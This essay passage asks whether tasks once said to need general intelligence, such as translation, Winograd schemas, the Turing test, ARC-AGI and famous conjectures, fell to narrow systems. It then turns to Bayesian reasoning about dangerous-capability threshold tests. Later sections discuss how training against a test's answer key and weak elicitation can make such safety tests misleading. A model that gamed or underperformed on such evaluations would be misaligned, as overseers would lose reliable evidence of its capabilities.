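### Translation

Shannon's 1950 paper lists machine translation among the possible developments of "the immediate future". In New York in January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English. The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, but the demonstration led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

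In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) argued from a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers of English understand that "pen" means a playpen here, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program will enable an electronic computer to determine" this.

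His reason was that the grammar and the nearby words don't show which kind of pen is meant. Readers can tell because they know roughly how big these things are, and that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, he replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". No encyclopedia could list everything people know, because they infer so much of it when they need it. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end.

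Bar-Hillel admitted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, and he advised having people correct the machine's drafts. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) was harsher, writing that a growing minority, himself included, thought it "quite certain" that unaided machines would never approach qualified human translators, even on technical texts. Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with his critique.

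Researchers at IBM found a way round the problem in the late 1980s. They took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate from them how likely each English word was to correspond to each French one. To translate a French sentence $f$, their system looked for the English sentence $e$ that maximises

$$P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

where $P(e)$ is the probability of meeting that sentence in English at all, and $P(f \mid e)$ is the probability that $f$ is its French translation. $P(e)$ favours good English, and $P(f \mid e)$ favours the right meaning.

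A system like this contains no facts about the size of boxes. If most pens in its training text are for writing, it will usually translate "pen" as the writing tool, and will usually be right. Bar-Hillel had warned that when a word nearly always has the same translation, the rare exception produces a sentence that makes sense but is wrong, and an editor may not notice. Even so, translations of this quality were useful to millions of people who only wanted the gist of a web page.

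Neural networks, which large translation services adopted from about 2016, dealt with the problem more directly. They represent each word as a list of numbers and adjust those numbers according to the other words in the passage, so "pen" gets different numbers near "toy box" than near "ink". The mathematician Warren Weaver had similarly suggested in 1949 that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy, arguing that context helps only a reader who already knows about the world. He didn't foresee that a machine could learn much of that knowledge from enough text.

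In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news, judged sentence by sentence. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the translations, and they preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw each sentence in the context of the whole document. Later large language models can process a whole document at once. They translate the story of Little John correctly and, if asked, explain the choice as Bar-Hillel did.

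Bar-Hillel was right that translating his example sentence requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that no machine could have it. Narrow systems refuted the idea that useful translation needs general intelligence. His claim was about translation as good as a professional's, and narrow systems did less to refute that, because the systems that handle his example best are general-purpose models with something close to the encyclopedia he thought impossible.

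### Tasks that looked easy

People also made the opposite mistake of underestimating how hard it would be for computers to recognize what they see. In 1957 Simon cited a program that could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A as a sign that machines were acquiring intuition and insight. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned for a group of summer workers to build a large part of a visual system that would eventually name the objects in front of it. Computers were still bad at naming objects when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Their recognition of objects in photographs improved sharply only in 2012, after researchers trained a neural network on more than a million labelled pictures.

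The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He noted that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that we see and move without noticing the work involved because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect these skills, while abstract reasoning is recent, so we do it slowly and with effort.

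How hard a task feels to us is thus a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. A developer might choose a threshold task because people need years of study to do it, then find that a narrow model passes it early but lacks an ordinary manual skill that the harm also requires.

### Search, feedback and examples

Games suit computers partly because, as Jonathan Schaeffer points out, the rules are fixed. A program can therefore simulate the game exactly and compute the position that results from any move. Kasparov understood the position well enough to dismiss most moves at a glance, while Deep Blue relied on checking vast numbers of them.

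In Go, automatic feedback mattered as much as the rules. A computer can work out who has won a finished game, so AlphaZero could learn from millions of games without a person judging them. Translation has no fixed rules and no automatic judge, but people had already translated an enormous amount of text. IBM's system relied on these sentences and their translations instead of picturing the toy box in the playpen, as a human translator does.

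A special-purpose program may therefore be able to do a task said to require general intelligence if a machine can make many attempts and quickly check which ones worked, or if people have already produced many examples. Attacking software meets the first condition, as Go does, because a tester's computer can often check within seconds whether an attack succeeded, whereas each attempt to grow a virus takes days in a laboratory.

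Simon and Newell drew a related distinction in 1957. They called a problem well-structured if it could be stated explicitly in numbers and solved by known methods, and they thought most important business decisions were not well-structured. One of their examples was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who is "searching for words, not numbers". The task has no fixed rules, and no formula can score the result. But employers have published thousands of sick-leave policies, and a language model trained on them can draft another in seconds.

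## Tests of understanding and reasoning that fell to language models

After chess, researchers who wanted a better test of intelligence looked for problems that no special-purpose program could solve. They turned to common sense, open conversation, puzzles with unfamiliar rules and research-level mathematics. Language models have since passed the best-known of these tests, often after developers trained or adjusted the models with the test in mind.

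These successes are harder to interpret than Deep Blue's, because a language model that passes a reasoning test can usually do many other things too, and we can't tell from the pass alone whether it needed any of those other abilities. Testing the same model on slightly changed versions of the task, and narrower systems on the original test, can help answer that.

### Winograd schemas

Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box in the pen resembles a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. One of the best-known pairs is:

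- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. The grammar stays the same, so a program that always picks the first noun gets only one of the two right. Readers choose correctly because they know that big things don't fit inside small ones. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes such pairs as seeming to require common sense. Hector Levesque, who proposed the challenge, also wanted pairs that a program couldn't solve by counting which words often appear together.

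Programs did no better than chance until 2018, when one scored 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, scored 90.1%, about as well as people do. Kocijan and colleagues note that every system that scored above 90% had extra training on problems of this kind.

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems like Levesque's, a collection called WinoGrande, and then filtered out those with giveaway words. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the remaining problems, while people scored 94%. Some of its success on Levesque's pairs therefore probably came from giveaways that he had failed to keep out.

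In 2018, Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word association could solve 37 of the 273 Winograd schemas, too few to explain a score of 90%. In one of them, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the owner has to "get it removed". People talk about removing trees far more often than removing roofs, so word association is enough to work out that "it" means the tree. Leaked answers seem to have mattered even less. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, but the model did only slightly worse on the rest.

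In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found a larger effect from a stricter scoring rule, which gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. Models that hadn't trained on the thousands of practice problems then did no better than chance, so much of the skill had come from those problems.

The fine-tuned RoBERTa that passed Levesque's test was a narrow system, although it had first learned from a large body of general text. It could say what a pronoun referred to but couldn't hold a conversation. General-purpose models later did well on WinoGrande, the harder version of the test. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it after seeing only five worked examples.

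### The Turing test

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questions. Jones and Bergen tested this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. The interrogators were students and paid online volunteers.

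In a Turing test where judges had to tell a person from a language model, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which is not reliably different from the 50% expected from guessing. Both models had instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%.

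Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords and turns the user's statements into questions. Interrogators judged it to be the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (21%), a far more capable model that was given no persona to play. A test that scores ELIZA about the same as GPT-4o is measuring something other than intelligence. Interrogators recognized GPT-4o by its helpful, polished manner, while ELIZA's evasive replies didn't sound like a modern chatbot.

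Yampolskiy's argument that the Turing test contains every other problem assumes that the judge may ask anything. In actual five-minute tests, judges mostly made small talk about hobbies and daily life. A program can handle that without being able to solve the problems a determined judge might set.

The ability to pass as human extends beyond American small talk. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder because of the language and the culture. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times, and undecided three times. That is too few games to rule out some skill at spotting the machine, but the judges clearly could not do it easily.

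### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed his own test in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

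ARC-AGI was meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, has replaced the puzzles twice as models caught up. The third version consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI.

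The contest entries in the table ran without internet access on limited hardware, while the companies' models had far more computing power. The scores also come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Winning contest entry | About 20% |
| 1 | Late 2024 | Winning contest entry | 53.5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (early version) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing |
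| 2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Winning contest entry | 24.03% |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| 2 | December 2026 | Winning contest entry | 91.25% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Frontier models | Under 1% (standard setup) |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (standard setup), 99.9% (adapted setup) |
| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (standard setup), 100% (adapted setup) |
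| 3 | December 2026 | Winning contest entry | 72.56% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the latest contest passed the grand prize mark of 85% on version 2.

Targeted training explains part of the rise. OpenAI had trained the early o3 on most of version 1's public practice puzzles, and its successor scored 3% when the puzzles changed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that even carefully designed sets of fixed puzzles can become vulnerable once developers produce training data aimed at them.

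Truly narrow systems have solved only some of the ARC puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on nothing but ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the public puzzles in version 1 but only 7% in version 2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a program that uses no neural network. It searches for the short rules that best account for the examples, much as a chess program searches for moves, and it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in version 2.

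The systems near the top of the ARC-AGI contests are built on general-purpose models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses an openly available language model, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write and test small programs that might transform the grids, and another copy checks and revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each copy tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these results to many separate design and training choices.

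Frieder's system is about as narrow a product as a program that only finds security flaws. But it depends on a model that learned from general text and code, and nobody has come close to its scores without such a model. That supports the first-system claim for ARC-AGI, though someone might later find a cheaper narrow method, as happened with many other tasks.

The gap between the two setups on version 3 matters for any test in which a model's failure is meant to reassure people. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so it can keep using earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard got past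 the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI turned on the two settings.

The standard setup is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. The adapted score is a better guide to what a model can do for a capable user, who would also turn on the settings. A tester who used only the standard setup would have badly underestimated Sol.

GPT-6 Astra also did well on Chollet's criterion of efficiency. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize observed it writing out the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, found this impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he denies that it is proof of general intelligence. He expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and the best results on tasks where a computer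 can verify the answer. ARC-AGI-3 can't test that prediction, because a program can always check whether the player has won a game.

### Mathematics

Special-purpose programs had already made progress in school mathematics. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved enough problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad to reach the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, with a proof checker in place of the rules of Go.

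The research institute Epoch AI responded with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred much harder problems. More than 70 mathematicians contributed, and the problems were new and unpublished so that no model could have memorised them, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Each has an exact answer that a computer can check but a model is very unlikely to guess.

When FrontierMath launched in late 2024, models solved about 2% of its problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to resist AI for several years at least. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes the recollections of a mathematician who later wrote problems for the test, describes a general feeling that models would stay below 5% for years. Within months they scored between 10% and 25%, and Epoch AI commissioned a harder tier.

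*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that a right answer on FrontierMath and similar tests doesn't guarantee good reasoning, citing evidence that models often reach correct answers through faulty steps. This objection applies much less to complete proofs of previously unknown results, which AI systems began producing in 2026.

**The unit distance problem.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a square grid give about $2n$ pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements that do slightly better, but he conjectured that the number of pairs always grows more slowly than $n^{1+\epsilon}$, however small the fixed number $\epsilon > 0$. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. As the blog Computational Complexity (2026) sets out the result, there is some $\epsilon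 > 0$ and a series of ever larger sets of points with at least

$$n^{1+\epsilon}$$

unit distances each.

The model used known mathematical tools where nobody seems to have tried them before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thought that AI could not only try every known method but also pursue a difficult line of reasoning for longer than a person could without being overwhelmed.

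**The Jacobian conjecture.** If the slope of a polynomial in one variable is the same non-zero number everywhere, its graph is a straight line, so one can work back from the output to the input. With several variables, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. If it is never zero, the map is reversible near each point. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant is reversible as a whole, as Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

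In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he used Claude Fable 5, which worked on the problem during the football World Cup final. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Tao noted that it is very quick to verify but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

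The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. If it is true, all the nontrivial zeros lie on one line, and the primes are about as evenly spread as they could be. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but in the attempt had raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

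Forecasters weren't expecting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus, which was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

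A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the result people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He thought earlier successes might have come on problems that happened to suit machines, but that nobody could say this about the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

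His argument is a bundle claim limited to work that someone can test. The evidence for breadth within mathematics is strong. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) mentions solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. A proof in number theory is much weaker evidence about work whose results take months to appear or that no program can score.

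It is also unclear how much of the Riemann proof was the model's own. Alpöge chose the approach and guided Claude to a promising simplified case, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The 377 results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance, though none is as famous.

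### Uneven ability on neighbouring tasks

General-purpose models have gaps in ability that would be very odd in a person. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol could settle a decades-old conjecture, but it scored poorly on simple puzzle games that a mathematician of that standard would have worked out in minutes. OpenAI was "puzzled" by how low the scores were.

Part of the gap came from the setup, and most of the rest closed quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same kind of games five weeks after OpenAI described Sol's results. The gap between knowledge and reasoning also narrowed quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026) noted that some language models scored above 90% on many tests of academic knowledge but below 20% on version 2 of ARC-AGI, and concluded that the two kinds of test were "orthogonal" challenges. By November, one model had scored 95.8% on those ARC-AGI puzzles.

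KataGo continued to misjudge rings of stones through years of retraining, whereas these gaps in language models lasted months. One possible reason is that developers change each new model's general training as well as training it on known weaknesses. Another is that developers work hardest on gaps that show up on public leaderboards. If the second reason matters more, gaps that nobody has built a test for may persist.

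No program can decide whether a reader has understood an explanation of a proof. A person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could give a lecture on the main ideas. Alpöge published no paper, and he first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. He later called that figure a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway.

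Models can also help explain proofs. Within two days of the announcement, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in the style of an ordinary paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the guide as a work in progress. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

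## What the record of failed predictions supports

Chess, Go and the tests that language models have passed seem to teach a general lesson about capability thresholds. As a list of premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Experts judged that certain tasks needed general intelligence.
2. Systems without general intelligence did those tasks.
3. Threshold tasks are of the same kind.
4. So systems with only narrow competence will pass threshold tasks.

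The conclusion matters most for stand-in tests and indicator tasks, where a system that passes without the wider abilities causes a false alarm. It doesn't make harm tasks less dangerous, because a program that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whether or not it can do anything else.

There is also a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine can instead rely on knowledge built in by its programmers or on vast amounts of practice. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and meets each new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, this table could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything else.

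OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

So we should expect more narrow successes wherever someone can supply the knowledge or the practice. The argument claims much more than that, and each of its premises has problems.

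### What the experts really said

Many researchers believed that work on chess would lead to general intelligence. In 1973 Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, among them planning, redefining the situation and learning from books. Chollet replies that people use these abilities to play chess, but a machine can play it without them. Researchers also expected the techniques behind a champion chess program to be useful for real-world problems, but *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that they weren't.

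People remember spectacular mistakes better than sensible guesses. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many early predictions and found that some of the famous ones were exaggerated. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a colleague who had spent time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. In a rarely quoted survey two years later, 42% of 67 computer scientists correctly predicted that machines would take more than 50 years to match adult human intelligence.

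Some judgements about what a task requires were also good. Shannon suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the time. Muehlhauser judges his criticisms largely correct and made for roughly the right reasons.

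We can't use well-known failed predictions to estimate how often experts are wrong, because people remember predictions selectively. A fair error rate would also be hard to work out. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score and rarely come with a stated level of confidence. But a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a task is impossible without general intelligence. Deep Blue refuted that claim about chess, regardless of how many sensible people had never believed it.

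The experts also disagreed with each other, so "experts judged" is a misleading summary, and their disagreement is a reason to distrust such judgements. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) argue in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the training can't be what led them there. They also list the conditions in which experts tend to judge well, including repeated tasks, problems that break into parts, and quick feedback. Someone who predicts what a future machine will need in order to do a task gets almost no feedback, and may wait decades for it.

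### Whether the machines did the same task

In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche (2017) attributes some of the machines' successes to lower standards. He writes that early researchers judged a translation system by how far it fell short of perfection, because they had intelligence work in mind, where one bad translation might cause a political crisis. Someone reading a foreign web page instead judges the system by how much better it is than no translation. Speech recognition systems also didn't have to be perfect, because an automated phone line that couldn't understand a caller could pass the call to a human operator.

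This is a good objection to counting translation as a narrow success. It doesn't apply to chess or Go, where machines won under the same rules as human players. People who want to do harm may also be content with the easier version of a task. For example, a fraudster who sends a million messages needs only a few of them to be convincing.

Darwiche's point also raises a problem for threshold tasks. A developer that uses written questions to test whether its model could guide a novice through building a weapon has replaced a hard task with an easier one. If systems could do easier versions of old tasks without being able to do the originals, a model might likewise answer the questions correctly without being able to guide the novice.

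### Feedback and general-purpose models

Weapons work lacks the quick, clear feedback that games give. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn messy work inside real organisations, which takes time. He adds that AI agents do worse where mistakes have serious consequences. Both points suggest that the record of games is a poor guide to weapons work.

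Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asks in reply whether skills learned from games, code and simulations might carry over to work where data is scarce. Narayanan agrees that extensive transfer would count against his view. So the question is empirical, and the answer could change with each generation of models.

There is a second reply, which I find more troubling for thresholds <br>

because it concerns the tests themselves. Weapons work gives poor feedback, but a written test about it comes with an answer key. A developer can train a model against similar questions and check every attempt at once, just as AlphaZero's games supplied their own results. The lack of feedback protects the world from the harm without protecting the test, so it widens the gap between passing and being dangerous.

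Unlike Deep Blue, most of the systems that have passed the best-known tests since about 2020 have been general-purpose models. A model that passes can probably do many other things, but it may still lack the skills that matter for a dangerous capability threshold. It might prove theorems and write software, yet fail to notice from a novice's muddled description that a laboratory step has gone wrong.

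These gaps may not last, however. Language models have closed some odd gaps within months, whereas Deep Blue would never have learned to discuss poetry. A general-purpose model that sets off a false alarm may therefore gain the dangerous capability later.

### Counting the cases

A count of past cases depends on the rules for including and classifying them. The table below uses these:

- A task goes in if someone said, before a machine did it, that it needed general intelligence or something close to it, such as common sense, or that a machine's success would be a sign of it.
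- The first system to do the task decides the classification, even if a cheaper one did it later.
- Loose coding accepts an easier version of the task, and calls a system narrow if the finished product did little else.
- Strict coding accepts only the task that the original claim described, and calls a system narrow only if its makers didn't start from a general-purpose model.

| Task | Source of the claim | First system | Loose coding | Strict coding |
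|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion-level chess | Hofstadter, 1979 | Deep Blue, 1997 | Narrow | Narrow |
| Champion-level Go | The New York Times, 1997 | AlphaGo, 2016 | Narrow | Narrow |
| Translation | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Loose: statistical systems, before 2016. Strict: large language models, 2020s | Narrow | General |
| Vision | The Jargon File, 1991 | Image classifiers, 2010s | Narrow | Left out |
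| Winograd schemas | Levesque, 2011 | RoBERTa, 2019 | Narrow | General |
| Turing test | Yampolskiy, 2012 | GPT-4.5, 2025 | General | Left out |
| ARC-AGI, version 1 | Chollet, 2019 | o3, 2024 | General | General |

Strict coding leaves out vision because there is no agreed date at which machines saw as well as people, and the Turing test because GPT-4.5 wasn't asked the searching questions Yampolskiy had in mind. The Riemann hypothesis is missing from both columns because Yudkowsky's remark about what people had named in advance came after the proof. Including it would add another general case.

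Laplace's rule of succession turns such counts into estimates. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced it in the eighteenth century while considering how confident we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. If $s$ of $n$ past cases came out a certain way, the probability that the next one will is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The extra numbers have the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a short run of successes never produces certainty.

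| Period | Loose: solved narrowly | Laplace estimate | Strict: solved narrowly | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | 5 of 5 | 86% | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Since 2020 | 0 of 2 | 25% | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Whole record | 5 of 7 | 67% | 2 of 5 | 43% |

The rule gives a chance of 25% to 86% that a narrow system will be the first to do the next such task, depending on the dates used and how the cases are coded. It provides no way to choose a figure within this range. It assumes that the cases are independent and that the underlying chance stays the same. Neither assumption holds here, since language models account for several of the cases and the drop after 2019 suggests that the chance changed. The rule also can't establish that a threshold task belongs on the same list as chess.

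The perfect score before 2020 is also weaker evidence than it seems. There were hardly any general-purpose models then, so almost any task that a machine solved had to be solved by a narrow system. A task that did need general intelligence would have stayed unsolved and so been left out of the count. After 2020 the bias favors general-purpose models, because most of the money has gone into them.

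We therefore can't use the number of failed predictions to estimate what share of threshold tasks a narrow system could pass. The record does show that confident people have been wrong about particular tasks, so we should test how much a pass means instead of assuming it.

### How much a passed test should change our minds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what we would need to find out. For a model that has passed a test, it can be written as

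$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{pass})}{P(H \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(D)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid D)}{P(\text{pass} \mid H)}$$

$D$ means that the model is dangerous in the relevant way, and $H$ means that it is harmless in that way. The left-hand side is the odds that the model is dangerous after it passes the test. These equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a dangerous model passes divided by the probability that a harmless one does.

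Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten of the models a developer tests is dangerous, and that dangerous models pass the test 90% of the time. Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 9. If harmless models pass 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the odds after a pass are 3 to 9, a 25% chance that the model is dangerous. The table shows this calculation for different pass rates among harmless models.

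| Harmless models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 67% | 1% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Anyone who believes that only a dangerous model could pass the test is assuming a number near the top of the first column. The history of chess and Go suggests that the true number may be much further down. A developer can estimate it by giving the test to systems it already knows to be harmless.

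In the 60% row, a pass barely raises the chance that a model is dangerous, but a fail cuts it from 10% to 3%. A test that is nearly useless as an alarm can therefore still provide some reassurance. That reassurance depends on dangerous models nearly always passing, which requires good elicitation. If weak prompting meant that only half of them passed, a fail in the top row would leave a 6% chance of danger instead of 1%.

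Even a 14% chance of danger may well justify strong safeguards when the possible harm is thousands of deaths. A developer can use these numbers to judge how much it has learned from the test, but it must still weigh the burden of safeguards against the harm of being wrong.

### Errors about timing

Being wrong about when a machine will do a task is different from being wrong about what the task requires. Simon was right that a computer would become chess champion, but his date was about thirty years too early. Hut thought Go might take a hundred years, and it took nineteen. Neither mistake shows that the task needed less intelligence than people thought, so neither supports the inductive argument. Timing errors still matter to developers, because a company that expects a threshold to be years away may not have its safeguards ready in time.

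Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI research group, had gathered. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and 34 of the 95 put the date 16 to 25 years ahead. They also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both the expert and non-expert groups.

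Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then compared the groups again. Researchers working on general intelligence put the date 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The data are sparse, and Muehlhauser warns that about 70% of a related collection of forecasts came from three groups of people.

Surveys about specific tasks are more useful here. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys in which Katja Grace asked AI experts about the same 32 milestones. The 352 experts who answered in 2016 did well, and by 2023 they had proved too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six. The 2022 group did badly. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the group's median predictions and some before the survey. The group expected AI to become good enough to win the World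 Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had reached that standard in 2019.

ChatGPT appeared three months after the second survey and met five milestones that the experts had placed four to ten years away. Their median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2037, but systems were settling famous conjectures by 2026.

The experts predicted the order in which machines would manage the tasks even less accurately than the dates. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual orders at only 0.1 to 0.2. This error is more directly relevant to the inductive argument than a wrong date is, because people who can't rank tasks by how hard they are for machines probably don't know what those tasks require.

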